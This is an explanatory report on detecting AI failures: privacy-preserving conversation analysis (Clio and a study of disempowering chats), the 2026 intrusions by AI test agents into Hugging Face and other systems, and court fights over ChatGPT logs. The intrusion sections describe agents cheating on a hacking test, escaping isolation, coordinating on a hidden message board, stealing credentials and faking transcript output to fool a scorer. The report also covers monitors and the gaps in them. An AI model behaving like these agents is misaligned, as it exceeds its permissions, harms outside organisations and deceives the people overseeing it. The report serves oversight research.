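*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of automated steps. A language model reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what the user wanted Claude to do. Software converts the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and uses them to sort the answers into groups. Another model reads a sample of answers from each group and writes a title and a short summary. The system then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start at "Writing assistance" and work down to "Assistance writing a dark comedy".

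Clio has four layers of privacy protection. Clio instructs its models to leave out private details when they describe a conversation, and again when they summarise a group. It discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model reads the summaries and removes groups that still contain private information. When Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final groups.

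These layers don't mathematically guarantee privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented patients and found that an outsider could sometimes extract a person's medical details. Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and described safeguards it was exploring. A later outside audit for the company failed to identify any user, but Annamalai and colleagues don't think the audit rules out their attack.

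Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, while one person reading them at two minutes each would need more than 3,300 hours. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right category 94 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. The test did not measure whether Clio can recognise a bad answer.

### What staff lose by not reading

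A summary contains only what the model was asked to describe. If a user asks how much of a medicine to take and Claude gives a dangerous dose, a model asked to describe the user's request may write "asks about a medicine dose". That summary leaves out the mistake, so an analyst who has only Clio's summaries can't come across it by chance, as a nurse reading a hospital chart might.

Rare failures can disappear too. If Clio kept only groups of at least 50 conversations, a failure that occurred once in 100,000 conversations would appear about 15 times in a sample of 1.5 million, too few to form a group of its own. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a pattern is absent. The model may also invent details or miss sarcasm, and an analyst who can't see the original conversation can't catch these errors.

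Grouping conversations reveals some things that a reader of single conversations would miss. Clio found a network of accounts generating search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Grouping can also expose gaps in other classifiers. Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged only 31 per cent of the conversations in a group of role-plays with sensitive themes, which a model had rated as highly concerning.

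Anthropic removes some of the protections for such safety work. It turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations. The promise in Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that employees get no access to raw conversations therefore applies only to some uses of the tool, such as research like the study of 1.5 million conversations, in which staff saw only ratings and summaries.

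### What "disempowerment potential" means

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values or what they did next. The researchers therefore measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead someone into one of these states. It has three forms:

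- Reality distortion potential: the user could come away with false beliefs. In a severe case, Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user leaves moral judgments to Claude, for instance by asking again and again whether a partner is abusive and accepting each verdict.
- Action distortion potential: the user leaves personal decisions to Claude, for instance by sending a partner its messages word for word.

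Reality distortion is the closest of these to an ordinary product failure, because its rating depends mainly on what Claude says. The severe ratings for values and actions depend largely on how much the user defers to Claude. Some people may be content to defer, and Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not in itself disempowering.

The researchers also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as during an acute crisis. Every rating was none, mild, moderate or severe.

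### From 1.5 million conversations to 110,000

The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with almost no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or about 7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated these on each scale and wrote descriptions of the relevant behaviour, which the researchers grouped and summarised as Clio does.

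To check the first step, the researchers ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Haiku discarded 11.7 per cent of the conversations in which Opus found moderate or severe potential. If it did the same with ordinary conversations, the study's rates are somewhat too low.

To check the second step, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus matched 74 per cent of these 350 ratings exactly and was within one level on 96 per cent. These conversations also came from people who had rated Claude, because pressing a thumb button shares the full text with Anthropic. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the main sample, so they could not check the classifier on it.

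| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | about 1,150 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | about 710 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | about 250 |

The rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and the last column shows each rate multiplied by the sample size. Signs of severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Disempowerment potential was also more common among users who were more vulnerable.

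Sampling error is small, about 12 per cent either way even for the 250 severe action cases. Classifier errors matter much more. Even errors of one level can greatly inflate the severe count, because moderate action cases were about 53 times as common as severe ones. If Opus rated just 2 per cent of the moderate cases one level too high, that would produce about 265 severe ratings, about as many as the study reported. The 1 in 6,000 figure is therefore much less certain than the 1 in 1,300, for which the same mistake would account for only about a tenth of the cases.

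The human check of 50 conversations reveals little about false alarms among ordinary conversations, because Sharma and colleagues deliberately included many that looked severe. They also did not correct the published rates for classifier error. In a separate test on harmful content, reported in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), six language models given paragraph-length definitions disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations. Even the lowest figure is more than twice the rate of severe reality distortion. Longer definitions reduced the disagreement to under 3 per 1,000 for the best models. The Claude study's definitions run to several pages, which should have reduced disagreement there too.

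The rates also varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. A chatbot used mainly for personal advice could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude even if it behaved identically on every topic.

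### Why users' ratings point the wrong way

Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the average rated conversation.

Ratings like these are worse than no ratings for a company that looks for failures through user feedback. Suppose users rate 100,000 conversations and give 70 per cent of them a thumbs-up. A thousand of the conversations contain a failure of this kind, and users approve of 80 per cent of those. The 30,000 conversations with a thumbs-down then contain only 200 of the failures, or 1 in 150, compared with 1 in 100 among all rated conversations. Staff who read only the thumbs-down conversations would find fewer failures per hour than staff who read at random, whereas a useful trigger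 would help them find more.

Ratings could also make the problem worse. A company that tested two versions of a chatbot and released the one with more thumbs-up might choose the version that more readily confirmed users' suspicions about their partners. Training a model on the same ratings could have a similar effect. Many users noticed GPT-4o's flattery and complained about it, but someone who believes the chatbot has finally understood them has no reason to complain.

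The risk that training encourages disempowering replies is less certain than the raw ratings suggest. Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, a program that scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had one of Anthropic's standard preference models pick the best. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as the average reply. The preference model was trained to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, which may have offset users' taste for disempowering replies, but it did not reliably steer Claude away from them.

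### What a thumbs-up can mean

The ratings don't prove that people like being misled. Users rate a conversation without seeing a more careful reply, and they may be grateful for the patience or practical help rather than for the part that Opus flagged. Many flagged conversations also ran to dozens of exchanges, and people who dislike a chatbot's answers probably stop sooner. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every topic area, so kinder ratings for relationship advice can't be the whole explanation. An experiment would separate these explanations if it randomly gave users a confirming or a questioning reply and asked them to rate it immediately and again a month later.

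The pattern changed when the transcript contained signs that the user had already been affected. Users who seemed to have acted against their values, or adopted value judgments that were not their own, gave fewer thumbs-up than average. But Anthropic's researchers identified many of these cases by expressions of regret, such as "you made me do stupid things", so low ratings nearly follow from how the cases were selected. The result for value judgments is even weaker because the researchers had no confirmed example to test that classifier on.

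Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations above average. This is the most important case for passive reporting, because someone who still holds a false belief doesn't know there is a failure to report. Complaints could reveal some messages people regretted sending, but they would be a poor way to find users whom Claude had helped convince that their family was spying on them.

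### Potential and actual harm

A conversation with severe potential for harm may not actually harm the user. For example, Claude may confirm a conspiracy theory, but a friend may then talk the user out of it. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual effects and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720 in the sample) and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent (about 270). They found no signs of distorted value judgments.

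The researchers consider these figures a likely lower bound, because people who regret a message seldom return to the same conversation to say so. Someone might also end a marriage on Claude's advice and realise only years later that it was a mistake. But false alarms would inflate the figures, and the researchers had tested these classifiers on only a handful of real examples, so the true rate could be higher or lower than reported.

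Looking at one conversation at a time also hides repetition. A user who asks Claude about the same partner every night for a month may produce 30 mild conversations and no severe one. Another user might account for several of the severe cases, so the rate of 1 in 1,300 conversations doesn't show what share of users were affected. Anthropic could study this by linking conversations from the same account, as it already does in safety investigations, but that would be more intrusive than the analysis it used here.

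Some ratings were plainly wrong, and the summaries help show which ones. One group of conversations that Opus rated as severe because users treated Claude as an authority included 15 to 20 with code comments such as "Problem solved, my master". In other conversations flagged for the same reason, the user played the master. A group rated moderately vulnerable consisted of role-play about fictional characters in crisis. Sharma and colleagues also found that summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts, so a convincing summary is not enough to confirm a rating.

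### A rising trend among people who rated Claude

Moderate and severe potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The researchers had to use rated conversations to measure the trend because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. Rated conversations are not typical, since Haiku's first screening kept about 22 per cent of them in the 5,000-conversation check but only 7 per cent of the ordinary ones.

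The trend could therefore come from changes in who rates Claude and why. Suppose users rate 5,000 conversations a month, and 100 of them, or 2 per cent, have disempowerment potential. If a better model then makes fewer coding mistakes and annoyed users submit 2,000 fewer ratings, the same 100 conversations become 3.3 per cent of the total. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. They ruled out a simple shift towards riskier topics, because the rates also rose within those topics.

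The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, which a new model alone would not explain. Anthropic also says that flattery has declined with each generation of Claude. The rise and this decline could both be real if users' behaviour changed faster than Claude's. Repeating the December sample each year with the same definitions and rating model would show the trend in ordinary conversations.

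### Anthropic as judge of its own product

Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, and the company controlled the data. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the behaviour of Claude models, including itself in about an eighth of the conversations. If it shares the other models' blind spots, it may miss replies that an independent reader would find alarming. It might also be stricter than a human. The small human check can't rule out either possibility.

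The results don't look like an attempt to flatter the company, since they include a rising trend and evidence that users reward a fault in its product. The researchers also published their rating instructions, so others can test the definitions and apply them elsewhere. But outsiders can't rerun the study on the original conversations, and they couldn't tell if a company had published only its more favourable findings.

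The researchers presented *Who's in Charge?* at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. No outside team appears to have repeated the study since, and nobody seems to have published a detailed criticism of it. Anthropic reports in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* that three outside institutions have run their own studies through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, so repeating the study on newer Claude conversations may be possible.

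Other researchers could start by running the published instructions on WildChat, a public collection of more than a million exchanges with ChatGPT. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analyses 100,000 English conversations from this collection. Using a rating model from another company and several human readers would test how much the ratings depend on Claude as the judge. The results would not confirm the rates for Claude, because WildChat's conversations are with older ChatGPT models and date from April 2023 to May 2024.

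## How the AI agent intrusions of 2026 came to light

Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the conversations they studied. Companies mostly avoid this problem when they test their own AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools), because the logs contain no customers' messages. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during such tests. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier, but it discovered its own part in the attack only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

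The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can find and exploit flaws in software. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The table includes OpenAI's earlier warnings as well as the intrusions.

| Event | First noticed | How | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet, May | Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw it | Public by August |
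| OpenAI agents scan the company's research network, June | 27 June | OpenAI's live monitor | Public by August |
| OpenAI agents take over an internal software server, from 26 June | 5 July | An outage, then an alert | Public by August |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | By 13 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | The victim's live monitor; OpenAI's contact with the victim | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
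| OpenAI agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI's live monitor | Public by August |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | August | Unclear | Government told in September |

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board that other agents had improvised on an internal server, and also saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI doesn't explain in its technical report what the team did next. On 27 June, a security monitor flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

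Agents kept using the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, closed the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had set up a new message board, about 60 hours before they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face.

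Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on these warnings. "Failed to act on" fits the June alert better, because the monitor worked and staff correctly identified the source. A report from an employee or a monitor has to pass through much the same steps as a user's complaint, and here the information never reached someone who would act on it.

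The decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. Staff expect agents in a hacking test to do things that would be alarming elsewhere, so a network scan was weak evidence of an escape. The message board was stronger evidence because the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

### How the victim found the attack

Hugging Face uses a language model to search security data for signals that deserve attention. Several of these signals together revealed the intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its security team cut the attackers' network access on 13 July, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC that day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That was about 58 hours after the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's data.

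Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

The company then had language models analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly released model that it could run on its own machines. Other investigators could face the same problem, and a company that discovers it during an attack will lose time.

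Hugging Face could reconstruct what the attackers had done, but on 16 July it still didn't know which model they had used or who was running it. OpenAI had that information in its logs but had not yet connected it to the attack.

### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

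While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

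OpenAI identified its agents nine days after they first took data from Hugging Face and four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. It might have identified them sooner by searching its own logs on 16 July. Hugging Face had said that the attacker was an autonomous system apparently built on security-research software, so any company testing such agents had good reason to check what its agents had been doing.

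Live monitors played a part in most of these discoveries, but OpenAI needed information from an outsider to understand what its monitor had found. Reports from people seem to matter in more ordinary failures too. In a study of generative-AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. That percentage may not apply to intrusions, because faults in a cloud service differ from agents escaping a test.

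### Cases with a thinner record

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest breach could have been more than three months old by then. The dates alone don't show whether Anthropic found the breaches through a monitor, a later search of its logs or a message from a victim.

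AI agents accessed the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, but this came to light only in August, and the government heard of it in September. The delay makes it unlikely that a live monitor led to a prompt response. But a monitor may have raised an alert that didn't lead staff to stop the agents, as happened at OpenAI in June.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies that have received less attention, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work.

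### What the outside reviewers could see

The review of the Hugging Face attack is the most detailed public account of how investigators search agent logs on a large scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

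OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The reviewers did not examine the warnings in May or OpenAI's response to the incident. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the reviewers state that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

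The reviewers had two main sources. The first was a copy of the message board, which held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The reviewers reduced these entries to more than 70,000 distinct messages and files from about 1,200 agents. The second source was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works).

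Hugging Face inferred from its own records that the agents attacked because they were trying to cheat on the test and expected to find its solutions on the site (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but concluded from the chains of thought that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers but believed the scorer would reject them.

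### A keyword search that missed most of the attack

OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for terms linked to known steps of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the reviewers drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 attack-related messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

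The keyword search had therefore missed about 70 per cent of the activity it was meant to find. Investigators who know some of the steps in an attack tend to find the agents that took those steps. Without the random check, the reviewers might have treated the 285 transcripts as nearly the whole incident.

For the third visit, OpenAI selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address and the prefix that agents used for their messages. This simpler search returned 1,196 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the reviewers traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author. Because the sample was small, the true share of messages traceable in either way could be as low as about 95 per cent. Many transcripts were also missing short stretches of activity, so the reviewers estimate that they had a little over 90 per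 cent of the agents' activity on the board.

The check works only for agents that posted on the main board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would not appear in the messages or the second set of transcripts. The reviewers searched for other channels and found several, but believe these carried only a small part of the communication.

### What models read and what people read

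Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Three people could not have read them in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read the full set twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or tampering with records. The model listed relevant passages and rated each from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up their findings.

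The reviewers themselves read many messages from the board and parts of many transcripts. Models had chosen most of these parts, though the reviewers also read some at random and some that OpenAI's staff had pointed out. The models wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for several of the twelve searches, the reviewers didn't have time to read much of the results.

The widely reported figure of about 700 agents that joined the attack comes from one of these searches, so it depends on how accurately GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the transcripts. Another search found that at least 96 agents, about 7 per cent, had faked the output of some commands in their own transcripts. The reviewers know this count is too low because the search missed cases they had found in other ways. An earlier search for deception had found none of the faked outputs.

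GPT-5.6 Sol also made mistakes a careful human probably would not have made. One copy left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

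GPT-5.6 Sol, which analysed the transcripts, was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. A second model from another company could have read a random sample of the same transcripts, and people could then have checked the ones on which the models disagreed.

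One search for agents that tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. The search may have missed some, but companies can't rely on agents to report one another.

Examining each transcript cost about $300. Anthropic's Clio summarised 100,000 chat conversations for $49, but those were far shorter, and Clio only had to describe each one briefly. A company could not afford to examine every agent run this thoroughly and would have to choose which to study.

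### Agents that tampered with the record

People who review logs normally assume that the system under review can't alter its own log. The agents in this case tried hard to alter theirs, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. The faked outputs the reviewers found were small tests and easy to recognise. The reviewers found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier parts of its transcript, but a fully successful forgery might have left nothing for them to find.

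The message board is slightly less reliable as evidence. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained much wider control of its systems. The agents could have deleted or changed messages before OpenAI made the copy, although the reviewers think this is unlikely. Storing a second copy of each log where agents can't reach it would let investigators compare the two.

The transcripts also lacked exact times for individual actions, so the reviewers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The estimates are precise enough for a general account of the attack, but not always for deciding which of two agents acted first.

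### Searching earlier training runs

After the attack, OpenAI used models to search millions of past training and test runs for similar behaviour. In runs that had contributed to the research model, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had increased during training. In one run, serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A monitor that tracked only the overall rate of unauthorised communication would have missed this increase, because that rate stayed roughly constant.

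These searches also found signs that could prompt future reviews. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. Reviewers could read a larger share of long runs on unsolved tasks, while still sampling the rest to catch problems that start elsewhere.

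### Promises of wider monitoring

Before the attack, OpenAI mainly monitored chains of thought from its staff's use of coding agents and gave less attention to research runs like these. It now aims to monitor every run where a model can use tools, including in training and testing, but its technical report gives no date for this. The monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, attempts to get round safeguards and similar behaviour.

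OpenAI wants to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. The most serious alerts will page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds. It also plans to add decoys that reveal intruders and automatic probes that regularly check whether its controls work.

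The rule on pausing addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than better monitors would, since staff can no longer let a run continue just because they see no need to stop it. It could also take up a lot of staff time. If OpenAI launched 50,000 agents and a monitor wrongly raised a serious alert about one in 1,000, staff would have 50 false alarms to investigate, which would take 25 hours at half an hour each. Under that pressure, they might dismiss alerts too quickly or raise the threshold for sending them.

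OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought. But OpenAI improved its searches after studying this attack, so the result is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect a different one. Outsiders could judge the monitor better if OpenAI published its recall on new, deliberately planted cases and its false-alarm rate on ordinary runs.

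## Outsiders' access to conversation logs

The reviewers of the Hugging Face attack could read agent transcripts because OpenAI invited them to. Companies are less willing to share their customers' conversations, which contain private information and may be evidence against the company, so outsiders have mostly studied conversations that users chose to share. The main exception is a copyright case in New York, in which a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations and later another 88 million.

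### Choosing 20 million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and several other news publishers joined later. They accuse OpenAI of training its models on their articles without permission and say that ChatGPT repeats passages from those articles. In May 2024 they asked for chat logs related to their content. OpenAI said it compresses older conversations for storage, so it would have to decompress billions of them to find every mention of The New York Times. The two sides agreed to use a sample instead.

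OpenAI and the publishers needed more than a year to settle the size of the sample. According to OpenAI's (2025) objection to the judge's order, the publishers first proposed a method requiring more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million, then accepted 20 million. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that they said they would keep asking for more. In August 2025 they picked nearly 20 million conversations from a list that gave details such as dates but not the text. OpenAI retrieved these and began removing names and other identifying details.

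The sample covers consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025), a law firm's newsletter. It ends about five months before the GPT-4o update that flattered users, so it can't show how often that version misled anyone.

The publishers had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of conversations related to their content, or 200 to 1,200 in the sample. Even 200 would be enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 14 per cent of its value. But that is only about eight a month, too few to show whether copying became rarer as OpenAI changed its models. At the same rate, a sample of 120 million would have contained about 50 a month.

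### Search hits or the whole sample

In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that concerned the publishers' work. One method it offered in a letter to the court (OpenAI, 2025) was n-gram matching, which looks for runs of consecutive words that also appear in an article.

OpenAI mainly argued that, by the publishers' own estimate, more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations were irrelevant to their claim of copying, and that handing those over would expose the private lives of people who had nothing to do with the case. It cited a dispute over the weight-loss app Noom, in which a judge had ordered a search for relevant chats instead of the release of everything from 2,500 users. It also cited *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, an insider-trading case in which an appeals court ruled that the regulator had no right to irrelevant wiretapped conversations.

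The publishers objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy. This argument was weak because the two sides had already negotiated search terms for other documents. In a separate letter, News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy concerns a pretext.

They had a better reason to want the whole sample. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, they also planned to study how often ChatGPT invented content and attributed it to them. N-gram matching would miss an invented article because it shares no text with a real one. Searching for a newspaper's name would find many of these inventions but would miss a close paraphrase that gave no source.

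Someone who sees only the hits can't tell what a search missed. OpenAI's first keyword search for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack missed most of the relevant activity, and only a random check revealed this. The publishers could have asked for the hits plus a random sample of the rest. But if they had read 60,000 unmatched conversations and found nothing relevant, the search could still have missed up to 1,000, perhaps more than it found. To limit the possible misses to 100, they would have had to read 600,000.

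Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November 2025 to hand over the whole sample. She wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why users were not protected well enough by its removing identifying details and by the case's protective order, which limits how the parties may use evidence. She also cited a case against Anthropic in which a judge had ordered the release of an entire sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered to release that sample, and that the judge there had not weighed the privacy of whole conversations.

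District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that he found the wiretap case different because ChatGPT users had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations, and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them. He also found no rule requiring the court to choose the least burdensome way of sharing evidence.

Conversations without copied text matter because OpenAI relies on fair use, an American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on whether the use harms the market for the original. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that ordinary conversations may show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the publishers' work. If someone asks for a summary of the day's news and then doesn't visit a newspaper's website, the newspaper may lose a reader even if ChatGPT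 copies no sentence. The same conversations could help OpenAI if they show that people seldom use ChatGPT this way.

This reasoning applies only to the lawsuit. An outside researcher who wants to know how often ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice has no similar claim to the logs. The protective order also keeps the publishers from sharing the sample, so people who study other failures may never see the sample's evidence of them.

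### What OpenAI delivered

Much of what is publicly known about the delivery comes from the publishers' request for penalties against OpenAI, which disputes their account. According to News Plaintiffs (2026), OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions. The judge said this came to over a thousand for each of 15.4 million conversations and called the result "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say this version still hid some of their names and web addresses, which made searching harder.

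The publishers also say that OpenAI replaced 10 per cent of the conversations they had chosen, because it had deleted some and failed to process others. The groups of replaced conversations they list add up to about 1.7 million, closer to 9 per cent. Replacements need not bias the results much. For example, if a tenth of the conversations were lost, and ChatGPT used the publishers' work in 8 of every 100,000 lost conversations but 4 of every 100,000 surviving ones, the true rate would be 4.4 per 100,000. The delivered sample would understate it by only about 9 per cent.

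The loss matters more for rarer kinds of conversation. The publishers say the sample now contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages to answer a question. Their expert estimated the size of the effect, but the estimate is redacted in the public copy of the motion.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more conversations. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe them as recently discovered. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the conversations date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. The set is more than four times as large as the first, but it can't be used to measure how often ChatGPT copied text after that. OpenAI had also objected that these conversations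 were incomplete and unrepresentative.

This second set raised doubts about what OpenAI had said it could search. In May 2025, an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, declared that the company had no mechanism for searching large sets of logs for particular content. The publishers say that when he testified in April 2026, he revealed that OpenAI had search tools and 88 million conversations from which it had already removed identifying details.

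Both statements could be partly true, because searching a prepared set doesn't require a company to decompress tens of billions of conversations. However, OpenAI keeps logs searchable for 30 days before compressing or deleting them, and the publishers argue that OpenAI could have searched each month's logs in that time.

The publishers asked the court in July to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. An OpenAI spokesperson called their allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In August the company denied misrepresenting its ability to search or breaking an order to preserve logs (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). It accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026).

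### Conversations that users hand over

Researchers can avoid a legal fight by asking users, instead of companies, for conversation logs. Zhao, Ren and colleagues built WildChat, the public collection of more than a million exchanges, by offering free access to ChatGPT's models through a website. In return, users agreed to let the researchers record and publish their conversations.

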